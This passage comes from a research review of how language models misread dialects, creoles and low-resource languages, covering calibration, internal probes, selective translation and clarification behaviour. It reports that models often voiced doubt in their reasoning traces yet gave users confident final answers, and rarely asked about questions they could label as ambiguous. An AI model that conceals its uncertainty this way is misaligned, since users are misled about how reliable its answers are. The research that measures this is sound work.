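| Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

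Calibration was worse outside English for every model except Olmo 3, which was badly calibrated in English too. Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, had the smallest gap among the other seven. But AUROC fell by 6 to 16 points for all eight models.

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this drop, because some guesses will be right and no confidence score can predict which ones. Even if confidence scores perfectly identified which answers were guesses, AUROC would be 0.89 at Llama 3's English accuracy of 61% and only 0.76 at its average accuracy of 41% in the other languages, because more of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. Llama 3's actual AUROC fell by 16 points, from 0.80 to 0.64, compared with 13 points in this hypothetical case. Most of the actual drop could therefore come from more frequent guessing rather than from less reliable confidence scores. Luck plays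 a much smaller part in ordinary conversation, where an assistant that misreads *moto* as a motorcycle will rarely book the right vehicle by accident.

A model can have a low ECE even when its accuracy is close to chance. Llama 3 got only 27% of the four-option questions right in Yoruba, but its ECE was 0.08, one of its best results. Its AUROC was 0.58, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23%, which is below chance and suggests a problem with the answer format, given how well-resourced the language is. The Chinese results still count towards its averages.

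Zhou and colleagues also used Belebele, a set of reading questions in 122 language varieties. It is closer to a test of comprehension, because the answer is in a passage the model can read. Llama 3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.66). Belebele includes Haitian Creole and several Arabic dialects, but one correlation across all the varieties cannot show whether creoles or dialects follow the trend.

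Models can be overconfident even when language is not the obstacle. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions from different cultures and found that most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported over 90% confidence. Those errors mainly reflect missing knowledge. A model asked about local life in a dialect could be overconfident about both what the words mean and what the answer is.

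### Confidence before the final layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 and Aya. Normally, only the last layer's output is turned into word probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same step to earlier layers to find the probability each one gave to the model's final answer. They then compared these probabilities with how often the answer was correct.

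In English, calibration was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 in Llama 3 and layer 26 in Aya, and worsened towards the end. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a way that many languages share, while the last layers adapt it to mostly English output. If they are right, the last layers lose some useful information about how uncertain the answer is.

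One method takes confidence from the single best layer, another averages several good layers, and a third chooses a separate group of layers for each language. All three improved calibration across the models without retraining. The third needs labelled examples in each language and a reliable language label for each message, both of which are hard to get for speakers who move along a creole continuum. None of the methods changes the answer itself, so the system would still need a rule for when to ask the user for clarification.

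### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Most of the examples are in well-resourced languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning can make a model more confident in other languages without making it more accurate.

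Researchers tuned three small open models and tested them on exam questions in up to 42 languages. The gap between confidence and accuracy was clearest in Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data. Accuracy in Yoruba barely changed, but confidence rose for all three models. Tuning apparently made the models more willing to commit to an answer, even in a language they understood no better than before.

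How much tuning worsened calibration depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all 42 languages, tuning Gemma 2 2B on the OpenHermes dataset raised accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.32. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 43.9% and ECE from 0.02 to 0.07. Calibration improved in one case, a harder test in 29 languages, where Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.5% and its ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.13.

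Label smoothing, a simple change to the tuning, removed much of the overconfidence. Training normally pushes the model to give the correct next word a probability of 1. Label smoothing sets this target slightly lower and spreads the remainder evenly over the other words, so training no longer pushes the model toward complete certainty. With label smoothing, Gemma's ECE after OpenHermes tuning was 0.04 instead of 0.32, with almost the same accuracy. The method needed no additional data in low-resource languages.

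However, Huang and colleagues did not measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Smoothing may lower confidence similarly on both. A fixed threshold would then make the model abstain more often in Yoruba without singling out its mistakes.

They did not test dialects either. African American English shares most of its vocabulary with the English in the tuning data, so tuning might well improve the model's comprehension of African American English more than it did for Yoruba. But if the tuning examples never use *BIN*, the model could become more confident in the standard reading of "She BIN married" without learning the correct one.

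### Agreement across languages

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question in several languages and have it answer only if its answers agree. This works best when the model lacks knowledge, because guesses tend to differ. If a model guesses independently among four options in three languages, the three guesses will match one time in 16.

Misunderstandings are a harder case. Suppose a system translates a Nigerian Pidgin message into English, French and Spanish, and the translator mistakes *don* for "don't". All three translations will contain the mistake, so the model will probably give the same wrong answer three times. That agreement would make the system more confident in the misreading. The method assumes that translation preserves the meaning, which is in doubt with a dialect or creole.

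Comparing the model's answer to the original message with its answer to a separate program's translation would avoid some of these shared mistakes, but the translation can introduce new ones. Fadli and colleagues used the translation model NLLB to put regional sentences into Indonesian before giving them to Jev. This lowered accuracy in 6 of 13 language versions and raised it substantially, by 12 points, only for Buginese, the language Jev understood worst. In a language the model already understands fairly well, a system that required the two answers to agree would withhold answers to many messages the model had understood.

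Comparing two different models may be a better check than comparing two translations. Of the 266 Indian English sentences, Jev was right and the best language model wrong on 106, and the language model was right and Jev wrong on 40. A system that answered only when the two agreed would have given no wrong answers on those 146 sentences, but it would also have withheld the 106 answers that Jev had right. When the models disagree, asking the user or consulting a third model would therefore make more sense than declining to answer.

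### Confidence in speech recognition

Speech recognisers also produce confidence scores. Whisper, which did poorly on Jamaican songs, builds its transcript from short pieces of text and gives each piece a probability. Software can combine these probabilities into a score for each word and include the scores with the transcript.

For the Jamaican phrase misheard as "I drop the gun", a recogniser might give *gun* a probability of 0.5 and *ground* 0.4. A language model given both probabilities could ask about that one word. A single score for the whole sentence would be much less helpful, because if the other three words scored 0.98, the average would be 0.86, which looks fairly safe.

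Word scores can also be too high after an earlier mistake, because the probability of each piece depends on the text before it. Once the recogniser has written "I drop the", *gun* fits much better than *ground*, so the recogniser might give *gun* a high score even though the error began when it took *drap a* for "drop the". Someone checking only the low-scoring words would probably check the wrong words.

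The tests of Jamaican, Chinese and Thai speech described earlier compared the models' output with correct transcripts or answers. To find out whether word scores give a useful warning, researchers would also need to check whether misheard words scored lower than the others within each dialect.

Even perfectly accurate confidence scores for each word would miss some misunderstandings. If someone says "She BIN married" and the recogniser writes "She been married", every word is correct and should get a high score, but the stress is lost.

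## Detecting failed comprehension from the input and the model's internal signals

A confidence score describes an answer, so it comes only after the model has interpreted the message. Software might detect a misreading more directly by recognising that a message is in a dialect or creole, measuring how improbable the wording is under the model, or looking for signs of confusion in the model's internal processing. The last method has the strongest experimental support, but the experiments used separate languages such as Swahili rather than dialects or creoles.

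### Recognising the variety

An American who asks a shopping assistant for "red pants size medium" wants trousers, but a British user wants underwear. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that an assistant should work out which English a user writes before acting. The request alone gives no clue, but the user's spelling, vocabulary and grammar provide more evidence as the conversation continues.

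The benchmark DialectLLM-Bench covers nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. Language models wrote dialogues in American English and then rewrote them in the other varieties, following rules that native linguists had checked. Of the 17 models tested, all from 2025, the best named the variety correctly about 70% of the time.

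When the models were wrong, they tended to choose the most common varieties, labelling Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British. No model reached 40% accuracy on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 got 33% of the Canadian dialogues right and called another 31% American, while Qwen3-235B got 15% right and called 69% American.

Mislabelling a dialect is often harmless. A model that labels Canadian English as American will rarely misread anything, because the two are so similar in writing. Mislabelling Indian English as British could matter more. Oh and colleagues suggest that such mistakes lead to later misunderstandings, but they tested only whether models could name a variety and pick a reply written in it, not whether models that misnamed a variety also misunderstood what was written.

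Scores on short dialogues can also overstate how well a model identifies varieties of English. A short dialogue often fits several varieties, and the researchers accepted any of them, so a model that tends to answer "British" or "American" will often be right. On the dialogues with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answers "British".

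Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on similar dialogues raised its accuracy on the shortest ones from about 30% to about 90%. On real text from six of the countries, without obvious clues such as place names, its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. This second result is probably closer to an assistant's accuracy in practice.

The benchmark includes Nigerian English but no creoles. A creole is easier to recognise when more of its written vocabulary is its own. Dent and colleagues built a fast filter that finds French-based creoles on the web by counting distinctive words. They tested it on 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole mixed with 9,800 in French.

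| Distinctive words required | Creole articles found, of 200 | French articles accepted by mistake, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 | 1,068 |
| 3 | 176 | 38 |
| 5 | 158 | 4 |
| 10 | 118 | 0 |

Requiring five distinctive words worked well on whole articles, but a one-line message may contain only one or none. An assistant that used this filter would have to either miss many short creole messages or wrongly flag many French ones. GlotLID, a trained classifier that runs much more slowly, found all 200 creole articles without a false alarm when the researchers limited it to three languages. However, it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which made the test easier.

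The word-counting method depends on a creole having its own spelling. Nigerian Pidgin has few common words that English lacks, and Dent and colleagues' list for it included ordinary English words about crime and pop culture. They expect the same problem with Jamaican Creole. They suggest searching for word combinations such as *no dey*, which negates an ongoing or habitual action, but have only done a preliminary experiment with this approach.

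This makes misunderstandings hard to detect, because the messages with the fewest distinctive words are often the easiest to misread. The detector and an English reader would both pick up a word such as *sabi*, but they may miss *layk*, especially if someone spells it "like".

Recognising a dialect may also be a poor guide to understanding it. Altakrori and colleagues asked 19 models to pick the variety of Arabic used in each exam question from six options. The models identified the variety in 18.4% of the dialect questions, when guessing would give 16.7%, but answered nearly half of the same questions correctly. NileChat-3B recognised only 0.2% of the Emirati questions as Emirati but answered 53.7% of them correctly, better than the average model.

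Models that were better at naming dialects tended to be better at answering questions in them, with a correlation of 0.43, but with only 19 models this could be chance (p = 0.07). Among the individual dialects, the correlation was statistically significant only for Moroccan (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence too, since five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

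Even a correct dialect label in the prompt may disrupt a model's answers. Gemma 3 12B recognised Syrian Arabic best, with 71% right, but its accuracy on the Syrian questions fell by 16 points when the prompt named the dialect. A system could instead keep the label out of the prompt and use it only to choose a stricter threshold or call a translator. A separate program may do better at supplying that label. CAMeL Tools, an existing dialect identifier, recognised 52.4% of the dialect questions after the researchers grouped its labels by region.

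### Asking a model which languages it knows

An easier option is to ask the model whether it knows a language. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models to list the languages they support, using 20 different wordings, and found the answers unstable. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from 1 to 183 languages, depending on the wording. Across all the wordings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed 187 languages, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed 18.

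To check these claims, the researchers had each model write a sentence in every language on its lists, then used GlotLID to test whether each sentence was in that language. Llama passed at least once in 134 languages, but English was the only language it both claimed and passed in under all 20 wordings.

For each language that a model had passed, they then asked the model whether it could write or speak the language, and which language a given sentence was in. The models generally answered yes to the first question more often than they got the second right, so they answered yes for some languages that they could not reliably recognise.

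In further tests in 203 languages, the models wrote stories and computer programs, held lessons and translated text. The models could decline tasks, but they typically attempted more than 94% of them and got far fewer right. GPT-5.4, the best translator, scored 45.5 out of 100 when translating into English and 35.4 when translating from English on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

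Some of these failures concern writing rather than comprehension. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a model fluent in Spanish and Portuguese may understand an instruction in Mirandese, a related language of Portugal, but write Mirandese badly. The programming tasks test comprehension more directly, because the model reads the instruction in one language and writes Python. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working programs for 85.5% of these tasks. Translation software wrote most of the prompts and may have introduced errors.

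The study draws its languages from a collection that includes Haitian Creole, but it groups its results by how much text each language has, so it gives no separate figure for creoles. Even a model's reliable claim to know a language would have limited use, because the model could know Jamaican Creole in general and still misread particular sentences.

### How probable the message is

Another possible warning sign is the probability of the message itself. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each token given the ones before it. A message in an unfamiliar dialect should contain more tokens that the model did not expect. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

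−(1/L) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A higher value means a more surprising message. Software can calculate this value before the model writes anything, so a system could, in principle, ask the user to clarify any message that scores above a threshold.

Probability does reflect how familiar a dialect is. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious Arabic dialect of Cairo with Sa'idi, the second most widely spoken dialect in Egypt. They rewrote Sa'idi sentences in Cairene, usually by changing one feature. They also made a nonsense version of each, for example by replacing the future marker with a letter that doesn't mark the future in any Arabic dialect. This gave 134 sets of nearly identical sentences.

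Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 50% of the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version still ranked above the nonsense one about 90% of the time, so the models had evidently learned something about Sa'idi.

But models did not always score lower in a less probable dialect. Eida and colleagues put the same grammatical features into Arabic exam questions and tested three of the models. With one feature changed, Sa'idi scores ranged from 1.7 points below the Cairene scores to 0.1 points above them. With two or more changed, Sa'idi scores were 0.8 to 3.9 points lower.

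The exam questions may not have been a good test of whether the models understood the changed words. Even when a question contained two or more nonsense forms, no model's score fell by more than 8.6 points, so the models could often find the answer without understanding those words. Misreading a future marker matters little in a chemistry question but could matter a lot in a message about when to send a payment.

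Two of the models, Jais 2 8B and NileChat 4B, preferred Cairene sentences about equally strongly. On questions they had answered correctly in Cairene, Jais got 6% to 7% wrong after one Sa'idi feature replaced the Cairene one, compared with 30% to 35% for NileChat. Most of NileChat's errors seem to come from unstable answers rather than difficulty with Sa'idi, because it also got 28% to 32% wrong when questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi were switched to Cairene.

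The study compared the models' overall preferences with their overall accuracy. It did not check whether the questions to which a model assigned low probability were the ones it got wrong, and a warning system would depend on that link.

There is also a more basic problem. If a message x can have several meanings m, its probability is the sum over those meanings:

P(x) = Σₘ P(m) × P(x | m)

The probability a model gives to a message is a total over the message's possible meanings, so it is high if even one meaning makes the message likely, whether or not the speaker intended that meaning. Suppose a model gives "red pants size medium" a high probability, and 99% of that probability comes from the meaning "trousers". The model is then 99% sure that the user wants trousers. If the user is British, they probably want underwear, and the message's high probability does not help detect the mistake.

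A familiar-looking dialect sentence can fail in the same way. Without the stress on "been", "She been married" is easy to read as casual standard English. A model that does not know the dialect meaning may find the sentence quite probable because it fits the wrong meaning. But a message full of unusual names, technical terms or typing errors may look improbable even though the model understands it. A system that asks for clarification when probability falls below a threshold would then question the user whose message the model understood.

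### Confusion in the reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before giving their final answer. The trace is usually in English even when the question is not, and the model often begins by translating the question. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used this behavior to study failed comprehension. Its main tests covered ten languages, from English and German to Swahili and Telugu.

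Some traces contain obvious signs that the model has misunderstood. In one example, a Korean problem involved calculating how much shorter a candle would be after four hours if it melted by 2 centimetres every hour. The small model Qwen3-1.7B misread "hour" as "minute" and calculated 480 centimetres instead of 8. Its trace then included a comment that this seemed like a lot and a question about whether it had misunderstood the problem. In another example, Qwen3-4B mistook a Swahili phrase about the digits 2, 5 and 1 appearing in a row for a statement about repeating decimals, then tried several translations without finding one that made sense.

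The candle problem gave the model a useful clue, because hardly any candle is nearly five metres long. Many dialect misreadings, such as "I drop the gun", make sense, so the model gets no such clue.

### Separating misunderstanding from difficulty

A wrong answer to a Swahili maths problem may mean that the model misread the Swahili or that it cannot do the maths. Kang and colleagues separated these cases with a second attempt:

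1. The model answers the question in the original language.
2. The model answers it again, but this time the researchers start its reasoning trace with a correct English translation, presented as the model's own understanding.
3. If only the second answer is correct, the question counts as a comprehension failure.
4. If the first answer is correct, the question counts as understood.
5. If both are wrong, the researchers leave the question out, because it may simply be too hard.

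Supplying the translation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 29.3% to 88.0% on Polymath-Low, a set of school-level maths problems. The researchers also tried taking the answer from the trace instead of the final response, in case the model had solved the problem but reported it badly. That alone raised accuracy only to 31.7%, while both changes together raised it to 90.1%.

To estimate how much of the gap came from comprehension, they averaged the gain from the translation with and without the other change:

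½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points

Qwen3-4B was 96.5% accurate in English, its best language, 67.2 points higher than in Swahili. Failed comprehension therefore accounts for about 87% of the gap and the final response for about 3%. The researchers attributed the remaining 10% to reasoning. In languages with more training data, the gap was much smaller, and failed comprehension explained a smaller share of it.

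The labels for individual questions are less certain. The models chose their words partly at random, so a model could fail the first time and succeed the second by luck. This matters most in languages the model handles well. In German, the translation raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, and some of the supposed comprehension failures may have been random errors. A model can also misread a question and still answer correctly, in which case the question wrongly counts as understood.

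### Which internal signals worked

Kang and colleagues then tried to predict the labels without using the second attempt. They compared several methods:

- **Hidden-state probe:** a small neural network reads the numbers in the model's last layer at the end of its trace and estimates whether the model understood. It learns from labelled examples.
- **Trained text classifier:** a separate language model learns the same task from the question and the trace.
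- **Token confidence:** software measures how strongly the model favoured particular tokens while writing the trace, using either the average or the lowest value.
- **Outside reader:** GPT-4.1-mini reads the question and the trace and judges whether the model understood.
- **Self-reflection:** the model itself answers yes or no when asked whether it understood the question.
- **Input likelihood:** software measures how probable the model found the question.

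Fewer than 14% of the questions were comprehension failures, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right more than 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that the detector flags and the share of understood questions that it leaves unflagged. A detector that never flags anything scores 50% on this measure.

They also included a random baseline, which flags questions in each language at the failure rate measured for that language in separate data. It therefore reflects that failures are common in Swahili and rare in Spanish, but it uses no information about the individual question. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The science questions come from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice set that also covers maths and engineering.

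| Method | Qwen3-4B, maths | gpt-oss-20b, maths | Qwen3-4B, science | gpt-oss-20b, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 85.5 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 60.1 |
| Trained text classifier | 85.2 | 66.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Average token confidence | 77.8 | 70.1 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Lowest token confidence | 71.4 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 63.8 |
| Outside reader | 71.7 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Random baseline | 66.2 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 50.5 |
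| Input likelihood | 64.9 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Self-reflection | 61.6 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 53.9 |

The probe was the best method in three of the four columns. On the maths problems, Qwen3-4B's hidden state was much more informative about failure than its own yes-or-no answer, which did worse than the random baseline.

Results for gpt-oss-20b were weaker. It understood more of the questions, which left fewer failures for training the detectors. On science questions, the lowest token confidence scored 63.8% and the probe scored 60.1%, and neither would be reliable enough to use alone. A detector that works well on one model may need substantial changes before it is useful on another.

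Input likelihood did badly even in a test with very different languages, where one might expect it to do well. On the maths problems, it detected none of Qwen3-4B's failures in seven of the nine languages other than English. Most of the failures it did detect were in Swahili, where it did about as well as the random baseline. It roughly distinguished the difficult language from the others without identifying the questions the model had misread.

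Even the best detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose a model misreads 130 of 1,000 messages, and a detector classifies both misread and understood messages with 85.5% accuracy. It would flag 111 of the misread messages and 126 of the understood ones. If the system asked the user about every flagged message, more than half of its questions would be unnecessary.

The test also doesn't show whether a detector can distinguish misunderstood language from other causes of wrong answers. The model had answered every question labelled as a failure incorrectly and every question labelled as understood correctly. The researchers had removed the questions that it got wrong even with a translation. A detector could therefore score well by recognising wrong answers in general. In real use, it might call a translator for a user whose message the model had understood but could not answer.

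### Languages the detectors had not seen

A detector for dialects would probably have to work on varieties missing from its training data, since nobody is likely to label failures for every variety. Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B's detectors on three languages they weren't trained on: French, Marathi and Wolof. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

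| Method | French, maths | Marathi, maths | Wolof, maths | French, science | Marathi, science | Wolof, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 9.5 | 25.0 | 76.8 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 70.5 |
| Trained text classifier | 26.2 | 38.7 | 86.1 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 63.6 |
| Average token confidence | 17.9 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 31.3 | 37.3 | 51.9 |
| Outside reader | 0.0 | 15.3 | 40.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 |

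Both trained detectors did well on Wolof, a West African language, which is the most encouraging result for detecting failures in a new variety. However, F1 tends to be higher when failures are common, so the difference in F1 between Wolof and French does not show that the detectors were better at recognizing failures in Wolof.

The French and Marathi results were mixed. In French, the probe did worse than average token confidence on maths and the classifier did much worse on science, although the researchers conclude that both trained detectors consistently beat average token confidence. Some scores also varied widely between runs, such as the probe's score of 25 for Marathi maths, which had a standard deviation of 25.

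Wolof is also a poor stand-in for Jamaican Creole. It is unrelated to English, so a model that does not understand a Wolof question will often have no plausible English reading of it. A detector could learn to recognise that kind of confusion and still miss cases where the model confidently misreads familiar words in Jamaican Creole.

### Selective Translation

Kang and colleagues used the probe in a method they call Selective Translation. The model first tries the question as written. If the probe flags a failure, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and the model starts again with the translation at the beginning of its trace. The table compares Selective Translation with translating no questions and translating all of them. All figures are percentages.

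| Model and task | Accuracy, no translation | Accuracy, selective | Questions translated | Accuracy, all translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 81.1 | 88.0 | 19.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 72.7 | 74.3 | 20.8 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 88.0 | 88.9 | 16.7 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 75.2 | 75.1 | 7.2 | 76.8 |

On maths, Qwen3-4B got 83% of the benefit of full translation while translating about a fifth of the questions. On science, it got 42%. The method helped gpt-oss-20b slightly on maths, where translating every question did not help, and made almost no difference on science.

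Most of Qwen3-4B's gain on maths came from Swahili, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 81.3%. The system translated 86.4% of the Swahili questions, so it was not very selective there. Simply translating every Swahili and Telugu question, and nothing else, would have worked about as well. The study's figures for each language imply that this rule would have given an average accuracy of 87.8% on maths. It would have translated a fifth of all the questions, almost the same share that the probe selected. On science, average accuracy would have been 74.9%, slightly better than with the probe.

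The probe did detect differences within a language. In Telugu, its F1 on maths was 62%, compared with 16% for the random baseline. But when the language is easy to identify and it is already known which languages cause trouble, checking each message adds little to average accuracy. It might add more on a creole continuum, where a single language label is often unreliable.

The method can work from only the start of a trace, which could be up to 32,768 tokens long. When Kang and colleagues gave the probe only the first 512 tokens, its accuracy on maths was 86.5%. With 2,048 tokens it was 87.6%, almost as high as with the full trace. A system could therefore save time by stopping a confused attempt early.

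### Applying these methods to dialects and creoles

All these detection results come from maths and science questions, and the study included no creoles and no matched pairs of a dialect and its standard variety. Maths makes misunderstandings unusually easy to find, because a misread condition often leads to an impossible or absurd result. But a model that takes "She BIN married" to mean that the marriage is over can write a sympathetic reply without running into a contradiction.

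The probe might still detect such a mistake if the model's hidden state retains some trace of the other meaning. That seems more likely when the model has learned the dialect but applies the wrong meaning. If it has never learned what stressed *BIN* means, its hidden state may look the same as it does for any easy English sentence. The experiments with Swahili and Wolof cannot settle either case, so researchers would need to test both.

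A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide. Outside developers may therefore have to rely on the text of the answer or, where the company makes it available, token confidence.

Correctly detecting a misunderstanding helps only if the system can then get a better translation. With GPT-4.1's translations of the Swahili maths problems, Qwen3-4B solved 85.3% of them, close to the 88.0% it solved with the reference translations. A translator that is less accurate on Jamaican Creole could get the meaning wrong, and the model would then restart with that error in its trace, stated as its own understanding of the input.

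## Whether models that notice confusion say so or ask

In tests in Swahili and other languages, models often expressed doubt about a message in their reasoning traces but still gave the user a confident answer. In standard English, models can often label a question as ambiguous when asked to, but in ordinary use they almost always answer such questions without asking what the user meant. None of these experiments used a dialect or a creole.

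### Doubt in the trace and in the answer

The closest evidence comes from a follow-up to the Selective Translation study. Kang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, measured how often four open reasoning models expressed doubt when they had misunderstood a question. The questions were school-level maths problems in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, with 125 problems in each. The evaluation had two stages:

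1. GPT-5.5 read each wrong answer next to the original question and decided whether the response had critically misunderstood it, for example by confusing two quantities or ignoring a condition. Slips in arithmetic did not count.
2. For each misunderstanding, gpt-oss-120b looked for an explicit statement that the wording, language or meaning was confusing or uncertain. It checked the trace and the final response separately. Routine phrases about first understanding the problem did not count.

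The table shows how many misunderstandings the first stage found among 1,250 answers per model.

| Model | Misunderstandings | All wrong answers | Misunderstandings as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 | 142 | 42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92 | 157 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 346 | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 358 | 433 | 83% |

In the second stage, the models often expressed doubt in their traces but then gave final responses that sounded certain. Users who see only the final response would get no warning of this doubt.

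Automated judges made both decisions, and gpt-oss-120b judged its own traces along with those of the other three models. The paper's description of its method mentions no human check. GPT-4.1 translated the Yoruba and Zulu problems, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from bad translations. The test format may also have discouraged the models from expressing doubt, because only a single final answer was graded and nobody could answer questions.

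Kang and colleagues measured doubt only for misunderstood questions, so their rates do not measure how well doubt in a trace separates misunderstood questions from understood ones. Reasoning models may also express doubt about the wording of questions they have understood. Suppose Qwen3-4B expressed doubt about 60% of the 358 questions it misunderstood and 20% of the 817 it answered correctly. An assistant that asked the user about every doubt would make 215 useful clarification requests and 163 unnecessary ones.

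### The kitten problem

In one of the Swahili problems, the Doubtfire sisters are driving home with 7 kittens from a shelter when their mother calls to say that the family's two cats have given birth. Patchy has had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12, so the family now has 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens.

gpt-oss-20b answered 55. In its trace, it first took the opening to mean that a sister runs a home for stray cats, then considered "to bring home" and "to drive home". It also considered whether the 7 animals were adult cats, called the phrase ambiguous and settled on kittens. The final response mentioned none of this. It stated that Patchy has 3 × 12 = 36 kittens and added the 12 and the 7.

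The model's mistake was to multiply Trixie's 12 kittens by three instead of the 7 adopted ones, but the doubts that the paper quotes from the trace are not about the phrase that caused this mistake. The model was right that the 7 animals were kittens, and how they were travelling did not affect the sum. If the model had asked the user about its stated doubt, the user would have confirmed that the 7 were kittens, and the answer would still have been 55.

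The final response included the working, so a user who saw "3 × 12" could have spotted the error. But 55 kittens is not an absurd answer, unlike a candle nearly five metres long, and a user in a hurry might well accept it.

### When a translator is available

Doubt is more useful if the model can act on it. Kang and colleagues tested two simple prompts on Qwen3-4B as comparisons for LUAR, a method that trains models to call a translator. Without LUAR training, the model got 8.0% of the school-level problems in Zulu right alone and 88.5% when the system translated every question, so it could gain a lot by asking for help.

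The first prompt gave the model a translation tool to call whenever it found the input hard to interpret. Accuracy in Zulu rose to 33.1%, which means that the model called the tool for some of the questions it needed translated but missed most of them. Results in Yoruba were similar, with 29.3% accuracy using the tool and 78.4% with full translation.

The second prompt told the model to solve the problem and then report whether it had understood the question. If it reported a failure, it got a translation and a second attempt. Even with the second attempts, accuracy in Zulu was only 4.5%. Since the model solved nearly nine in ten translated problems, it can have reported a failure on at most about one Zulu problem in twenty. Across all the tests, which included much harder maths, it reported failures on 15% of questions. It may have been reporting that problems were difficult rather than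 that it couldn't understand the language.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how models judge ambiguous questions in standard English with how they answer them. One example is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They used 1,000 questions from an existing dataset, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. They tested ten models, all fairly old by now, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

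When asked to decide whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the models usually gave an answer in more than 95% of responses and almost never refused. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5-nano classified the responses.

The models were worse at detecting ambiguity than the paper's title suggests, because many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones as ambiguous would flag 658 of the 1,000 questions, and 61% of those would be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of all the questions. If it asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question, it would question the user about two thirds of their messages and choose which ones hardly better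 than at random. GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It recognised about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones, so it rarely detected an ambiguity that it could have asked about.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made them even less likely to ask a clarifying question. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. An assistant that looks up information before replying might do the same with a dialect message it has misread. If it misreads *moto* as "motorcycle" and finds several hire firms, the search results will make the request look clear.

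The researchers suggest that models learn not to mention ambiguity because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they did not test this explanation. The instruction to answer the question directly may also be part of the reason.

### A game in which researchers can check the questions

In open conversation, it is often hard to tell whether a clarification request was necessary. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, avoided this problem with a game in which a person describes one of three grids of coloured squares and the model has to pick the right one. Since the researchers know which grid the person meant, they can check whether a question was needed and whether the reply helped. The descriptions were in English, and human listeners chose correctly 92% of the time.

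The models first played without asking questions, then played again with an instruction to ask when uncertain. GPT-5-mini got 91% of the descriptions right in the first round and asked questions on 13% of them in the second. It had got 71% of that 13% right in the first round, so it tended to ask about the harder ones. These figures imply that it asked about roughly two fifths of the descriptions it had earlier got wrong, although most of its questions were about grids it had already identified correctly.

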